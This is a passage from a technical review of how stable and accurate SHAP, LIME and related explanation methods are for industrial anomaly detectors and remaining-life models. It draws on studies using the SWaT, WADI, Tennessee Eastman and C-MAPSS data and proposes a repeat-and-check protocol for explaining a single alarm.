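Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often repeated SHAP explanations disagree. They used four data sets about people (two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes), with 8 to 16 inputs and between 392 and 45,960 rows. They trained five types of model, from decision trees to a transformer (a kind of neural network), and explained the predictions with Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling. Each explanation used 100 background examples and up to 1,024 coalitions or model evaluations.

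The researchers tested two sources of change separately. They first kept the model fixed and drew five different background sets, then kept the explainer's settings fixed and changed the training seed. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations to compare for each prediction. As a baseline, they generated rankings by randomly disturbing one common order, then counted how many pairs of real explanations disagreed more than these rankings did. Any difference in which inputs made the top three exceeded this baseline.

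With Kernel SHAP, the transformer and random background rows, the top three inputs changed in 24% of pairs on the income data, 28% and 49% on the two credit data sets, and 30% on the diabetes data. The ordinary distance between the attributions almost never exceeded the threshold set for it. Small differences were enough to change the list, as with pressure and flow in the example.

On the larger credit data set, the top-ranked input differed between the two runs in 43% of pairs. This data set has ten inputs, which form only 1,024 coalitions, so Kernel SHAP could evaluate them all. Nearly all of this variation must therefore come from the choice of background rows. On the small credit and diabetes data sets, the top-ranked input differed in only 4% and 6% of pairs.

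The transformer gave one applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk, but repeated explanations of that prediction disagreed. In one run the top three inputs were loan amount, existing credits and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account and credit history. No input was in the top three in more than three of the five runs, whereas the median applicant in the same data had three inputs that were there in at least four. A detector's average stability score and the model's confidence are therefore poor guides to whether the explanation of a particular alarm is stable.

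Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer did on the two small data sets, and less on the two large ones. Models trained on small data sets can differ more from each other, but four data sets are too few to establish a general rule.

SHAP's top-three lists changed less often between repeats when it used more background examples. On the larger credit data, raising the number of examples from 100 to 1,600 cut the share of lists that changed from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows removed the disagreement. On the small credit data, about 9% to 13% of the lists for the neural networks still changed even with every row, because 16 inputs form 65,536 coalitions and SHAP sampled only 1,024 of them.

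**Compressing the background set gave mixed results.** Hwang and colleagues tested Compress Then Explain, which picks rows that together resemble the full data. It reduced disagreement about the leading input on the larger credit data set from 43% to 32%. Using 100 cluster centres instead made the runs agree closely, but between 78% and 90% of the explanations on that data set had different top three inputs from the explanation computed with all training rows. For the decision tree the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for random rows. The cluster method rounds each input to a value that occurs in the data, but the combination may never have occurred, such as a closed valve with full flow in a plant.

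Conditional replacement did not remove the problem either. On the diabetes data, 84% of pairs of runs had the same top three features, compared with 77% for marginal replacement.

### Longer inputs make it worse

A flattened sensor window has far more inputs than these data sets. The closest example in the same study is a set of heart recordings summarised by 278 inputs. Kernel SHAP kept only the ten largest attributions, as the SHAP library now does by default, and the top three changed in 78% to 84% of pairs.

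Event logs, which record the steps of a business process in order, show a similar pattern. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) explained ten cases from each of 22 data sets, using ten random seeds per case. They calculated the VSI from the smallest set of top-ranked events that reproduced each prediction. With a neural network, LIME's scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 and tended to fall as the sequences got longer (a correlation of −0.66). The correlation was much weaker with boosted trees (−0.16).

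Kernel SHAP scored at least 0.78 for the neural network on seven data sets with at most 26 event types. It scored between 0.23 and 0.34 on three data sets with more than 300 event types, and ran out of memory on the other twelve. An older comparison, *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020), had found SHAP almost perfectly stable on event logs, so SHAP's good reputation may depend on short inputs or on which version of the algorithm an analyst uses.

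### How boosting picks one of several similar sensors

Retraining can change an explanation even when SHAP calculates every attribution exactly, because a model can use either of two correlated sensors and predict equally well. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 data sets. In one example, an input ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

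Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied a possible cause in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. If two pressure gauges are almost interchangeable, a tiny numerical difference decides which one the first tree uses. The paper's hypothesis is that the remaining errors then favour the same gauge, and its lead grows with every tree.

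Their small example has two inputs $A$ and $B$ with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and a target $y=A+\text{noise}$. The first step fits $A$ and removes a fraction $\eta$ of its effect, which leaves $(1-\eta)A$ plus noise. In the next step, the possible gains are

$$\text{gain}(A)=(1-\eta)^2\qquad\qquad\text{gain}(B)=\rho^2(1-\eta)^2$$

At a correlation of 0.9, $A$'s gain is 23% larger, so the algorithm chooses $A$ again. But this choice is correct, because the target depends only on $A$. If the target depends equally on both inputs, this simple form of boosting alternates between them, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that real boosted trees behave differently because of their depth, their thresholds and the random choice of inputs for each tree. The evidence for first-mover bias therefore comes from their experiments.

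In the main experiment, they generated data with 50 inputs in ten groups of five and varied the correlation within each group. They repeated every method 50 times on new data and calculated the average rank correlation between the resulting importance lists:

| What SHAP explained | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
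| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 |
| Average of 30 models with different seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

The proposed remedy, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), trains 200 models with varied settings and gives each tree only 10% to 50% of the inputs. It then discards the inaccurate models, selects up to 30 of the rest that use the inputs differently from one another, and averages their SHAP values.

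The very large model was the least stable even without correlation and also predicted less accurately, so it is not clean evidence for first-mover bias. A second test is more convincing. As Caraker and colleagues added trees to a single model, one input's share of its group's credit kept growing, but the share stayed flat when they spread the same total number of trees over independent models and averaged the results.

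On breast cancer data with 30 inputs, including 21 pairs correlated above 0.9, explaining one tuned model gave a stability of only 0.38. Averaging over seeds raised it to 0.86, and DASH raised it to 0.93. On housing data with milder correlations, DASH raised stability from 0.969 to 0.978, which was not a statistically significant difference. In simulations with curved effects, interactions and a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.81 for one tuned model, 0.86 for seed averaging and 0.89 for DASH. Seed averaging therefore achieves most of the improvement and is much simpler to set up, although DASH ran faster in these tests because it explained fewer models.

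Averaging can also increase the credit given to an irrelevant input. In another simulation, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, and only one affected the target. DASH gave the irrelevant input 8.9% of the credit, compared with 6.8% for a single tuned model. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH's figure rose to 17.3%.

In a companion paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can simultaneously reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. Suppose one good model relies more on gauge A and another relies more on gauge B. A single ranking that puts either gauge first is wrong about one of the models. Declaring a tie avoids that error but leaves the pair unordered. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

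### Evidence from machine data

Few studies of machine models repeat the explanation to check whether it holds. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) describes the reliability and stability of explanations for anomaly and fault detectors as a research gap. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) warns that LIME can give vastly different explanations for similar observations, but takes this finding from general research.

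In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explained remaining-life predictions for 40 test engines from the C-MAPSS jet-engine data. They used integrated gradients and occlusion, which sets a few readings at a time to zero and records the change in the prediction. Adding random noise of 0.05 standard deviations to every reading hardly changed the explanations, with a rank correlation of about 0.98 for both methods. When they trained the same type of recurrent network with another seed, the correlation between the two networks' explanations was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion.

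An explanation that changes little under sensor noise can therefore depend heavily on the training seed. The comparison covers only two networks and does not test SHAP or LIME. It also ranks individual readings, and the totals for each sensor might agree more closely.

Some studies average attributions over time before comparing them. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) covers the first 100 samples after each disturbance in the Tennessee Eastman plant and averages each input's attributions over several windows, since neighbouring measurements differ little. Averaging gives a clearer picture of a fault but hides whether successive windows have the same explanation.

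Most of the evidence on instability comes from tabular data and event logs. Its percentages do not apply to a plant, but the same causes of instability do. Sampling error grows when the same number of samples covers more inputs, and a sensor window has many inputs. A model's reliance on one redundant gauge over another can also be arbitrary, as it can with redundant columns in a table. The published figures provide little evidence about overlapping windows, control loops or changes of operating regime.

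### When two methods disagree

In the toy model of bearing temperature and vibration, SHAP gave temperature four times as much credit as vibration, while the noise form of LIME gave them equal credit. Both were correct because they measure different quantities, so the engineer needs to choose the one that matters for the decision. Averaging the two results would give a number with no clear meaning.

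Explanations can also differ because the models do. Balfaqih and Arief found that the lists of the top five inputs for different model types had an average Jaccard index of only 0.44, although the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. Replacing the top five inputs with their averages changed the predictions about four times as much as replacing random inputs, so the attributions did reflect what each model used, and the models had learned different patterns from the same records.

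Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. For example, marginal SHAP and LIME gave the same pattern for the two identical thermometers only because both tested the model on inputs where the two thermometers had different readings.

### What the remedies fix

Fixing the random seed lets an auditor reproduce an explanation exactly, so engineers should record the seed. But this hides the variation between seeds without reducing it. If a pressure sensor ranks first with half of all seeds and a flow meter with the other half, every run with the same fixed seed will rank the same one first.

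Using more samples slowly reduces sampling error but does not affect differences between retrained models. Averaging several runs has much the same effect. If SHAP evaluates every coalition, averaging five runs with 100 background examples each gives the same result as one run with all 500. Separate runs also show how much the results vary.

**S-LIME** adds samples until a statistical test indicates that a new run would very probably select the same inputs. **Bayesian LIME** gives each coefficient a credible interval, a range that contains it with a stated probability under the method's assumptions. It can also estimate how many more samples are needed to narrow the interval to a chosen width. Hwang and colleagues point out that the evaluation of Bayesian LIME did not address disagreement in rankings. Both variants address LIME's random sampling but not the physically impossible windows it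 generates.

Averaging explanations over models removes much of the arbitrary choice between redundant sensors. However, the average describes a group of models, and only one of them raised the alarm. If the deployed detector relies on a broken gauge and most of the others do not, the average can hide the problem. Caraker and colleagues recommend using DASH to check the production model's explanations and suggest recording both results.

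**Intervals** are most useful for the difference between two sensors. Suppose five retrained models give pressure 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 more credit than flow. The average difference is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.27, so

$$z=\frac{0.2}{0.27/\sqrt5}\approx1.6$$

Caraker and colleagues treat a pair as unstable if $z$ is below 1.96. With only five models, the usual $t$-test would require 2.78. This pair falls below both thresholds, so the engineer should report a tie. They calculate the number of models needed as $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across models. With that many models, the average has a 5% chance of putting the pair in the wrong order if the errors are normally distributed. Six models are enough with these figures, but a true difference of 0.05 would require 82, and it would make more sense to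 inspect both sensors.

### Why a stable explanation can be wrong

An explanation can be stable without being informative. A program that always lists the sensors alphabetically is perfectly stable, but its list doesn't depend on the model. Attention weights, which show how heavily a transformer uses each time step, are a less obvious example. Nguyen and colleagues also tested these and found them as stable under noise as the other explanations, but the weights could not single out a sensor because they were the same for every sensor.

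Exact calculations can also repeat the same error. In the earlier example of pressure A at sea level and pressure B at altitude, SHAP gave B a quarter of the credit although the model was not using it. Every run would give the same result because there was no sampling error. Amoukou and Brunel also describe the opposite error, in which an input that influences the prediction can receive an attribution of zero because its positive and negative contributions to different coalitions cancel out.

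### A protocol for one alarm

These steps assume that each player is a sensor or a group of redundant sensors, and that the background set comes from the right operating regime. The numbers are rules of thumb, not established standards.

1. **Run the explanation ten times**, with a new random seed and a new background draw each time. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that estimates for LIME and SHAP depend little on the number of runs, although five was slightly too few on one data set.
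2. **Count how often each sensor is in the top three.** Hwang and colleagues use four out of five runs as an illustrative limit, but a sensor that belongs there only half the time would pass by luck in 19% of cases. Requiring nine out of ten cuts this to about 1%.
3. **If no sensor passes, use four times as many samples and background examples**, which should roughly halve the random error, and repeat the test once. If the result is still unclear, explain larger groups of sensors.
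4. **Explain the next two windows.** The sensor should stay in the top three unless an event has entered or left the window.
5. **Explain the same alarm with five retrained models.** Engineers can train these once per model version and store them. Any that do not raise the alarm should be left out of the count and recorded. If the sensor is in the top three for at least four of the five, the finding does not depend much on the training seed.
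6. **Compare a second method** only after deciding what each one measures, and record any disagreement.

The engineer can reasonably name a sensor that passes steps 2, 4 and 5. If a sensor passes step 2 but fails step 5, the engineer can still say that the deployed model relies on it, but should also list the correlated sensors that the other models relied on. If several sensors keep changing places in the ranking, the engineer should name them as a group. If no sensor passes, the engineer should report that the explanation did not identify one.

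The first round takes 17 explanations per alarm, not counting any from a second method. Mishra and colleagues measured 18.7 seconds per explanation for Kernel SHAP on SWaT, and at that speed the round takes a little over five minutes. Operators can't wait that long to respond to an urgent alarm, so they should follow their normal procedure and use the repeated explanations in the investigation afterwards.

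## Testing attributions on anomalies whose source is known

When someone deliberately alters a sensor in an attacked testbed or a simulator, the correct explanation of the resulting alarm is known. Researchers can then check the attributions directly by ranking the sensors by attribution and seeing how close the altered one is to the top. Repeating an explanation can't provide this check.

Most researchers use either top-k recall, mentioned earlier, or the average rank. The average rank is the altered sensor's position in the ranking divided by the number of channels, averaged over all anomalies, so lower is better. Tenth place among SWaT's 51 channels gives 0.20. Sorting those channels at random would give an average rank of about 0.5, a top-3 recall of 0.059 and a top-5 recall of 0.098.

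A faithful explanation can still score poorly. If a false tank level makes a controller start a pump, the detector may respond to the pump, and a faithful attribution will then rank the pump first. The scores measure the detector and the explanation together. A technician looking for the cause needs that combined result, but it may not show which of the two was at fault.

### Ranking channels by raw error

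Fung and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind, with 156 manipulations from three plants. Of these, 43 came from SWaT and 24 from the Water Distribution (WADI) testbed, a model of a city water network in Singapore. They created the other 89 in the Tennessee Eastman simulator. When an attack on the water plants altered several devices at once, the researchers scored each device separately.

They trained five types of detector. Three are the neural networks described earlier that predict the next reading: a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM). The other two examine each channel separately. An autoregressive model (AR) predicts a channel from its last ten values, and PASAD measures how far a channel's recent pattern departs from its normal one.

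The simplest way to explain an alarm needs neither SHAP nor LIME. It ranks the channels by their own error at the moment of the alarm. Earlier results looked promising: Kravchik and Shabtai had located eight of ten SWaT attacks from the channels with the highest errors. Fung and colleagues found much lower accuracy when they included every manipulation that each detector noticed:

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Altered channel ranked first | Altered channel in top ten | Average rank |
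|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

For every detector, the channel with the highest error was the altered one in fewer than 40% of cases. AR and PASAD detected the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues suggest that this is because these two detectors do not model relations between channels. When a pump responds correctly to a false level reading, its behaviour is unusual if the pump is considered alone, so these detectors give it a high error too.

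### SHAP at the moment of the alarm

Before applying explanation methods to the attacks, Fung and colleagues compared them in an artificial setting. They took a window of normal data and treated the model's own prediction as the true next reading, which made the error zero. They then shifted one channel in the window by two standard deviations, so that this shift was the only source of error. Three methods did best:

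- SHAP.
- The saliency map, which multiplies each reading by the slope of the error with respect to that reading.
- LEMNA, a relative of LIME that fits a mixture of regressions instead of a single linear model.

LIME did worse, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. With the CNN on SWaT data, SHAP placed the shifted channel about six times closer to the top of the list than raw error did. But the test puts raw error at a disadvantage, because the shift changes the input window but not the reading that the prediction is compared with. The test also leaves out the plant's reaction to the shift.

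On the real attacks and simulated anomalies, the order reversed. These are the average ranks at the moment of the alarm:

| Method | CNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.171 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.193 | 0.214 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.221 | 0.248 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.236 |

SHAP was the best of the three explanation methods but still did worse than sorting the errors, which requires no extra model evaluations. In a plant with 51 channels, the difference is two or three places in the list.

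One possible reason is that SHAP explained only the prediction for the channel with the highest error. Suppose a false tank level makes a controller start a pump, and the flow downstream then has the highest error. If the network predicts flow mainly from earlier flow readings, SHAP's explanation of the predicted flow will give the tank level little credit, even though the false level caused the error. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the saliency map used the total error over all channels and did no better.

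### Alarms that come too early or too late

The timing of the alarm matters more. If the alarm sounds at the first false reading, the 50-step input window ends just before that reading. SHAP can then distribute credit only among normal readings, while the raw error already includes the false one. Ten steps later, a fifth of the window comes from the anomaly. After 50 steps the whole window does, but by then controllers and neighbouring equipment may have reacted, making their readings unusual too.

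In one SWaT attack that Fung and colleagues describe, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger an alarm. The GRU detected the attack more than 100 seconds later, once the shutdown had disturbed other channels.

They sorted the alarms by how long after the start of the anomaly they came. The table adds up the alarms of the three networks and gives the range of their average ranks:

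| Steps from start to alarm | Alarms | Raw error | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 146 | 0.200–0.253 | 0.207–0.279 |
| 50–99 | 31 | 0.101–0.228 | 0.071–0.113 |
| 100 or more | 125 | 0.087–0.149 | 0.182–0.220 |

In the middle interval, which contained only about a tenth of the alarms, SHAP beat raw error with the CNN and the GRU and matched it with the LSTM. For late alarms, raw error was clearly better with all three networks.

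The rows contain different anomalies, and those that take longer to detect may also be harder to locate. A second comparison avoids this problem by explaining the same anomalies at a different time, using a window that begins exactly when the anomaly does. SHAP's average rank improved to 0.167 for the CNN, 0.139 for the GRU and 0.171 for the LSTM, but this was only about as good as raw error, which scored 0.164, 0.146 and 0.177. LEMNA was clearly better than both, with scores between 0.083 and 0.112.

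An operator doesn't know during an alarm when the anomaly began. Using this timing is more realistic in a later investigation, when an engineer can take data from the historian and try several possible start times. Explanations can then help even if the detector missed the incident. For missed anomalies, SHAP's average rank was between 0.172 and 0.195, compared with 0.334 to 0.379 for raw error.

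### Valves and pumps that are only on or off

Accuracy also depended on the type of device. These are the average ranks from Fung and colleagues for windows that begin with the anomaly, again as ranges over the three networks:

| Altered channel | Raw error | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.152–0.162 | 0.149–0.181 |
| Actuator with continuous settings | 0.306–0.385 | 0.039–0.059 |
| Actuator with discrete states, such as on/off | 0.330–0.361 | 0.275–0.333 |

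SHAP was excellent at finding continuous actuators and poor at finding on/off ones. Fung and colleagues think the explanation methods fail for on/off devices because they treat the states as ordinary numbers. But some of the difference may come from the plants, since the Tennessee Eastman valves are continuous, while SWaT's pumps and valves have only a few fixed states.

Marginal replacement adds another difficulty. An on/off device in the wrong state still has a value that occurs in normal operation, and only the timing is wrong. Suppose a valve is open in 90% of the background examples, and an attacker holds it open while the tank is already full. When SHAP replaces the valve's state, it stays open nine times out of ten. If the valve doesn't interact with other inputs, its attribution is

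$$f(\text{open})-\bigl[0.9f(\text{open})+0.1f(\text{closed})\bigr]=0.1\bigl[f(\text{open})-f(\text{closed})\bigr]$$

This is a tenth of the effect of closing the valve. Conditional replacement would use examples with a full tank, in which the valve is normally closed, so it would show almost the full effect.

### Adding several scores together

Since raw error works better for sensors and explanation methods for continuous actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. They put the raw error $e$, the saliency map $g$ and the LEMNA attribution $l$ on a common scale and added them, with extra weight on the explanation methods for actuators:

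$$s_j=\begin{cases}e_j+g_j+l_j & \text{for a sensor}\\ e_j+\beta\,(g_j+l_j) & \text{for an actuator}\end{cases}$$

The combined score located the altered channel better than any single method at most times after the alarm. The best weights $\beta$ were between 1.5 and 3.25, depending on the plant and the timing. With the CNN and $\beta = 2.5$, accuracy was highest 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, so it makes sense to recompute the explanation after a short wait instead of relying on the first window.

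A sum like this has no clear meaning as an attribution, but it helped find the cause of anomalies whose source was known. Its advantage may be smaller in a new plant, because the researchers compared weights on the same anomalies they used to measure accuracy. The sum also leaves out SHAP and LIME, so its results are not evidence that combining those two would help.

### LIME at the level of chance

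Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, tested LIME on recorded attacks. They explained the alarms of an LSTM on SWaT and WADI, averaging the attributions over the 50 time steps after each alarm. They compared LIME, SHAP and LEMNA with their own method, a factorization machine, which fits a weight for each input and each pair of inputs. The table shows the version of their method that weights the single-input and pairwise parts equally. The WADI figures cover only attacks that altered a single device.

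| Method | SWaT: ranked first | SWaT: in top five | SWaT: average rank | WADI: ranked first | WADI: in top five | WADI: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 10.2% | 0.359 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.366 |
| SHAP | 6.3% | 21.3% | 0.291 | 70.7% | 71.8% | 0.154 |
| LEMNA | 6.2% | 20.4% | 0.302 | 69.5% | 72.0% | 0.117 |
| Factorization machine | 6.8% | 18.4% | 0.341 | 52.6% | 74.4% | 0.123 |

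LIME never ranked an attacked device first. On SWaT, it put one in the top five about as often as a random list would. The default settings described earlier could cause these poor rankings, because the altered copies of the window never contain a reading outside the normal range. But neither this study nor the one by Fung and colleagues reports its LIME settings, so the cause is uncertain.

SHAP's results differ greatly between the two plants. WADI has only nine attacks on single devices, so each one changes the percentages by at least 11 points, and a few easy attacks could account for much of the difference. A high score on WADI alone is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

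The factorization machine did better than SHAP on SWaT attacks that altered several devices, with an average rank of 0.154 against 0.189. Over all SWaT attacks, however, SHAP had the better average rank and ranked more of the attacked devices in the top five.

### What grouping readings by device adds

All these explanations were computed for individual readings or for channels added up afterwards. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested whether treating each device as one player works better. Their classifier detected 21 of the 28 SWaT attacks in their test data. For each detected attack, they averaged the attributions over the whole attack and looked at the top-ranked device.

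They report that ShaTS identified an attacked device in 14 cases and Kernel SHAP in six. Counting only cases where the top-ranked device was one that was attacked, their attack-by-attack results give slightly lower figures of 13 and five. ShaTS identified the correct treatment stage in 19 cases and Kernel SHAP in eight, while random guesses would be right in four or five.

In an attack on the chemical sensor AIT504, ShaTS gave it 91.7% of the importance. SHAP gave it 17.8% and ranked another sensor first, with 17.9%. In an attack on the valve MV504, neither method could have named the right device, because MV504 is not among the 51 logged channels. ShaTS still identified the correct stage.

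An explanation can also concentrate on the wrong component. In two attacks whose targets included pump P101, ShaTS gave 88% and 92% of the importance to the neighbouring pump, P102. SHAP also ranked P102 first both times, so the classifier probably relied on it. The classifier was trained on labelled data from the same four days of attacks and may have learned to treat P102's state as a sign of an attack. If so, both methods correctly identified what the classifier relied on, even though it was not the source of the anomaly.

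The advantage of ShaTS may not come from grouping alone. Kernel SHAP had 3,428 coalitions for 690 inputs, or about five per input, while ShaTS had up to 880 for each of its 44 devices. A fair test of grouping would give both methods the same number of model evaluations. The scores are also averages over complete attacks, so they don't show how either method performs in the first seconds of an alarm.

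### What conditional replacement adds

Mishra and colleagues compared Kernel SHAP and ShaTS with their own method, which replaces one sensor at a time with its readings from similar normal windows. They used detectors trained only on normal data and scored 36 SWaT attacks:

| Method | Top-3 recall | Top-5 recall | Top-10 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.059 | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.138 |
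| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.513 | 0.601 |
| Retrieval, UMAP search | 0.481 | 0.523 | 0.638 |
| Retrieval, autoencoder search | 0.537 | 0.601 | 0.694 |

Mishra and colleagues credit the improvement to conditioning on the state of the plant. But ShaTS uses marginal replacement, as Kernel SHAP does, so conditioning cannot explain the jump from 0.055 to 0.393, which is 70% of the total gain. Grouping is a likely cause, and the number of samples may be another.

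Kernel SHAP's result is suspiciously low. It did no better than a random order on SWaT, and its top-3 recall on a computing system with ten channels was 0.311, where chance gives 0.3. In the other studies, SHAP found attacked SWaT devices more often than chance would. Mishra and colleagues don't report the settings they used for SHAP, so poor settings could explain the difference. The 0.055 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how well SHAP can work on sensor data.

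The increase from 0.393 to 0.537 is better evidence for conditional replacement, but it also has more than one possible cause. ShaTS computes Shapley values, while the retrieval method measures only what happens when one sensor changes. Running the same one-sensor calculation with randomly chosen normal windows would isolate the effect of conditioning, but the only such result Mishra and colleagues show is the heatmap described earlier. The increase also amounts to about five attacks out of 36.

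Retrieval with the autoencoder search had higher top-3 recall than ShaTS with all five types of detector. Its recall ranged from 0.425 to 0.564, compared with 0.332 to 0.475 for ShaTS.

Even the best version placed none of the attacked devices in its top three for 14 of the 36 attacks. It placed all of them there for 17 attacks and some of them for five.

Mishra and colleagues also tested methods that try to learn which channels influence which others. The best of these, AERCA, had a top-3 recall of 0.290, and two others, RCD and CIRCA, scored zero. Learning causes from the data therefore does not easily solve the problem of correlated sensors.

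### Shorter windows locate more attacks

Top-3 recall also fell as the window grew, as the earlier figures for the autoencoder search showed. With the UMAP search, Mishra and colleagues measured a drop from 0.564 for ten steps to 0.481 for 50 and 0.393 for 200, then a rise to 0.425 for 500. A long window may contain normal data, the attack and the plant's reaction, which would fit the timing results from Fung and colleagues.

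A longer window did better on another score, which measures how soon an attacked device enters the top three and how consistently it stays there. Both searches scored highest with 50 steps, at about 0.50, compared with 0.436 and 0.413 with five steps. A detector that will run during an attack may therefore need a longer window than one used only to locate the source afterwards. These results apply to attacks that last minutes, and much longer windows could work better for a fault that develops over days.

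### Faults in real equipment

Tests on real faults are harder to score because nobody altered a particular sensor. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, asked technicians which measurements were relevant to two faults. One was a failing temperature sensor in a building's ventilation unit, which reports 12 measurements. The other was a partial fuel pump failure during flight on a small aircraft, with 16 recorded measurements. The detectors received single snapshots, not time windows.

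The correct explanation $\beta$ divides a total of 1 equally among the measurements that the technicians chose and gives the rest zero. The error is the average absolute difference from the attributions $B$ over all $D$ measurements:

$$\varepsilon=\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\bigl|B_j-\beta_j\bigr|$$

An explanation that gives every measurement zero has an error of $1/D$, which makes a useful comparison:

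| Explanation | Ventilation unit | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| SHAP | 13.1% | 7.4% |
| LIME | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Zero for every measurement | 8.3% | 6.3% |

Integrated gradients had the lowest error but was only slightly better than an explanation with no content. SHAP and LIME were worse than the empty explanation. This doesn't prove that they ranked the wrong measurements first, because the error also depends on the scale of the attributions. If the absolute attributions add up to no more than 1, the largest possible error for the aircraft is $2/16=12.5\%$. LIME's error was larger, so its attributions can't have been on the intended scale. Comparing ranks would have been more informative.

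Sipple and Youssef's choice of reference may have helped integrated gradients. They compared each anomaly with the nearest of a set of normal examples drawn from different operating modes. Fung and colleagues used the average of the normal data instead, and in their artificial test integrated gradients did worse than the simple saliency map. The two results are compatible if a realistic reference matters as much as the method. The evidence is thin, though, because the 406 ventilation readings and 448 aircraft readings come from just two faults.

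Mishra and colleagues also applied their retrieval method to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors and two million recorded observations. They worked with Paul Wurth, a furnace engineering company that employs one of the authors. Its process engineers confirmed that the method had identified the correct groups of sensors in nearly all the anomalies they examined. The paper doesn't report how many anomalies they examined or compare the method with SHAP or LIME.

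In the same study, the researchers added artificial faults to the furnace recordings, including spikes, slow drifts and signals that dropped to zero. The method consistently found the altered sensors. But a change made to a recording is easier to explain than a change in the plant itself, because the other sensors don't react to it. SHAP also did well in the artificial test by Fung and colleagues, which had the same limitation, but it did worse than raw error on the real attacks.

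### From attacks to wear

Most of this evidence comes from attacks, which start at a definite moment and make a particular device report false values or act wrongly. Wear develops gradually, and the sensors report it correctly. A worn bearing may raise temperature, vibration and motor current together, so no single sensor is the right answer. Early wear also causes small changes, and Fung and colleagues found that smaller changes were harder to locate. The correlation between SHAP's rank and the logarithm of a manipulation's size was between −0.50 and −0.60.

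The evidence also depends heavily on one small water plant. All four studies of attacks use the SWaT recording, and the ShaTS paper reports no other test. The attacks took place over four days, so methods that researchers repeatedly develop and compare on them may partly fit the peculiarities of one plant and one team of attackers. Except for the comparison by Fung and colleagues, the studies also set out to present a new method or a new way of applying one, and the researchers ran the competing methods themselves. Engineers choosing between methods should repeat the comparison on data from their own plant, giving each method the same number of model evaluations.

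Simulators can also produce wear faults whose source is known. In *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues simulated a steel mill with 42 variables and introduced four kinds of anomaly, including extra friction on the rolls, less efficient bearings and less efficient motors. Their best detector found 89% of the motor faults, 69% of the bearing faults and 49% of the friction faults, so many faults would have raised no alarm for an attribution method to explain.

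Every anomaly had a known cause, but the explanations were scored by faithfulness and stability, not by whether the affected variables ranked first. The motor fault would have been the easiest to check because it affected only one variable. SHAP's explanations of that fault were more concentrated than those of other faults, but the published scores don't show whether they were concentrated on the right variable.

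## Judging explanations of remaining-life and fault models without a known answer

Explanations of remaining-life models can't be checked against a known answer, because a worn engine has no altered sensor that an attribution should identify. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* that the internal features of such models typically encode remaining life rather than the state of any particular component.

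Fault classifiers have a similar problem. The label may record that a cooling valve stuck, but the classifier may detect the fault from a temperature elsewhere. Without a known correct explanation, researchers instead check whether the prediction changes when they remove the highlighted readings, whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and whether the explanation agrees with a simpler model or an engineer.

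### Removing the highlighted readings

A deletion test ranks the readings by attribution, replaces the top ones with a neutral value and records how far the prediction moves. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should move quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank window and restores the top readings. Studies of remaining life often call the deletion score "selectivity".

Suppose a bearing monitor computes a score of $0.1T+V$ from temperature $T$ and vibration $V$. Temperature is now 80 and vibration is 6, so the score is 14. Their averages are 75 and 1.

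| Replacement value | Score without temperature | Score without vibration | Score without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 13.5 | 9 | 8.5 |

For the same model and readings, which explanation scores higher can depend on what replaces the removed readings. When zeros replace them, removing temperature lowers the score by 8 and removing vibration lowers it by 6, so an explanation that ranks temperature first scores higher. When averages replace them, removing vibration lowers the score by 5 and removing temperature lowers it by 0.5, so an explanation that ranks vibration first scores higher.

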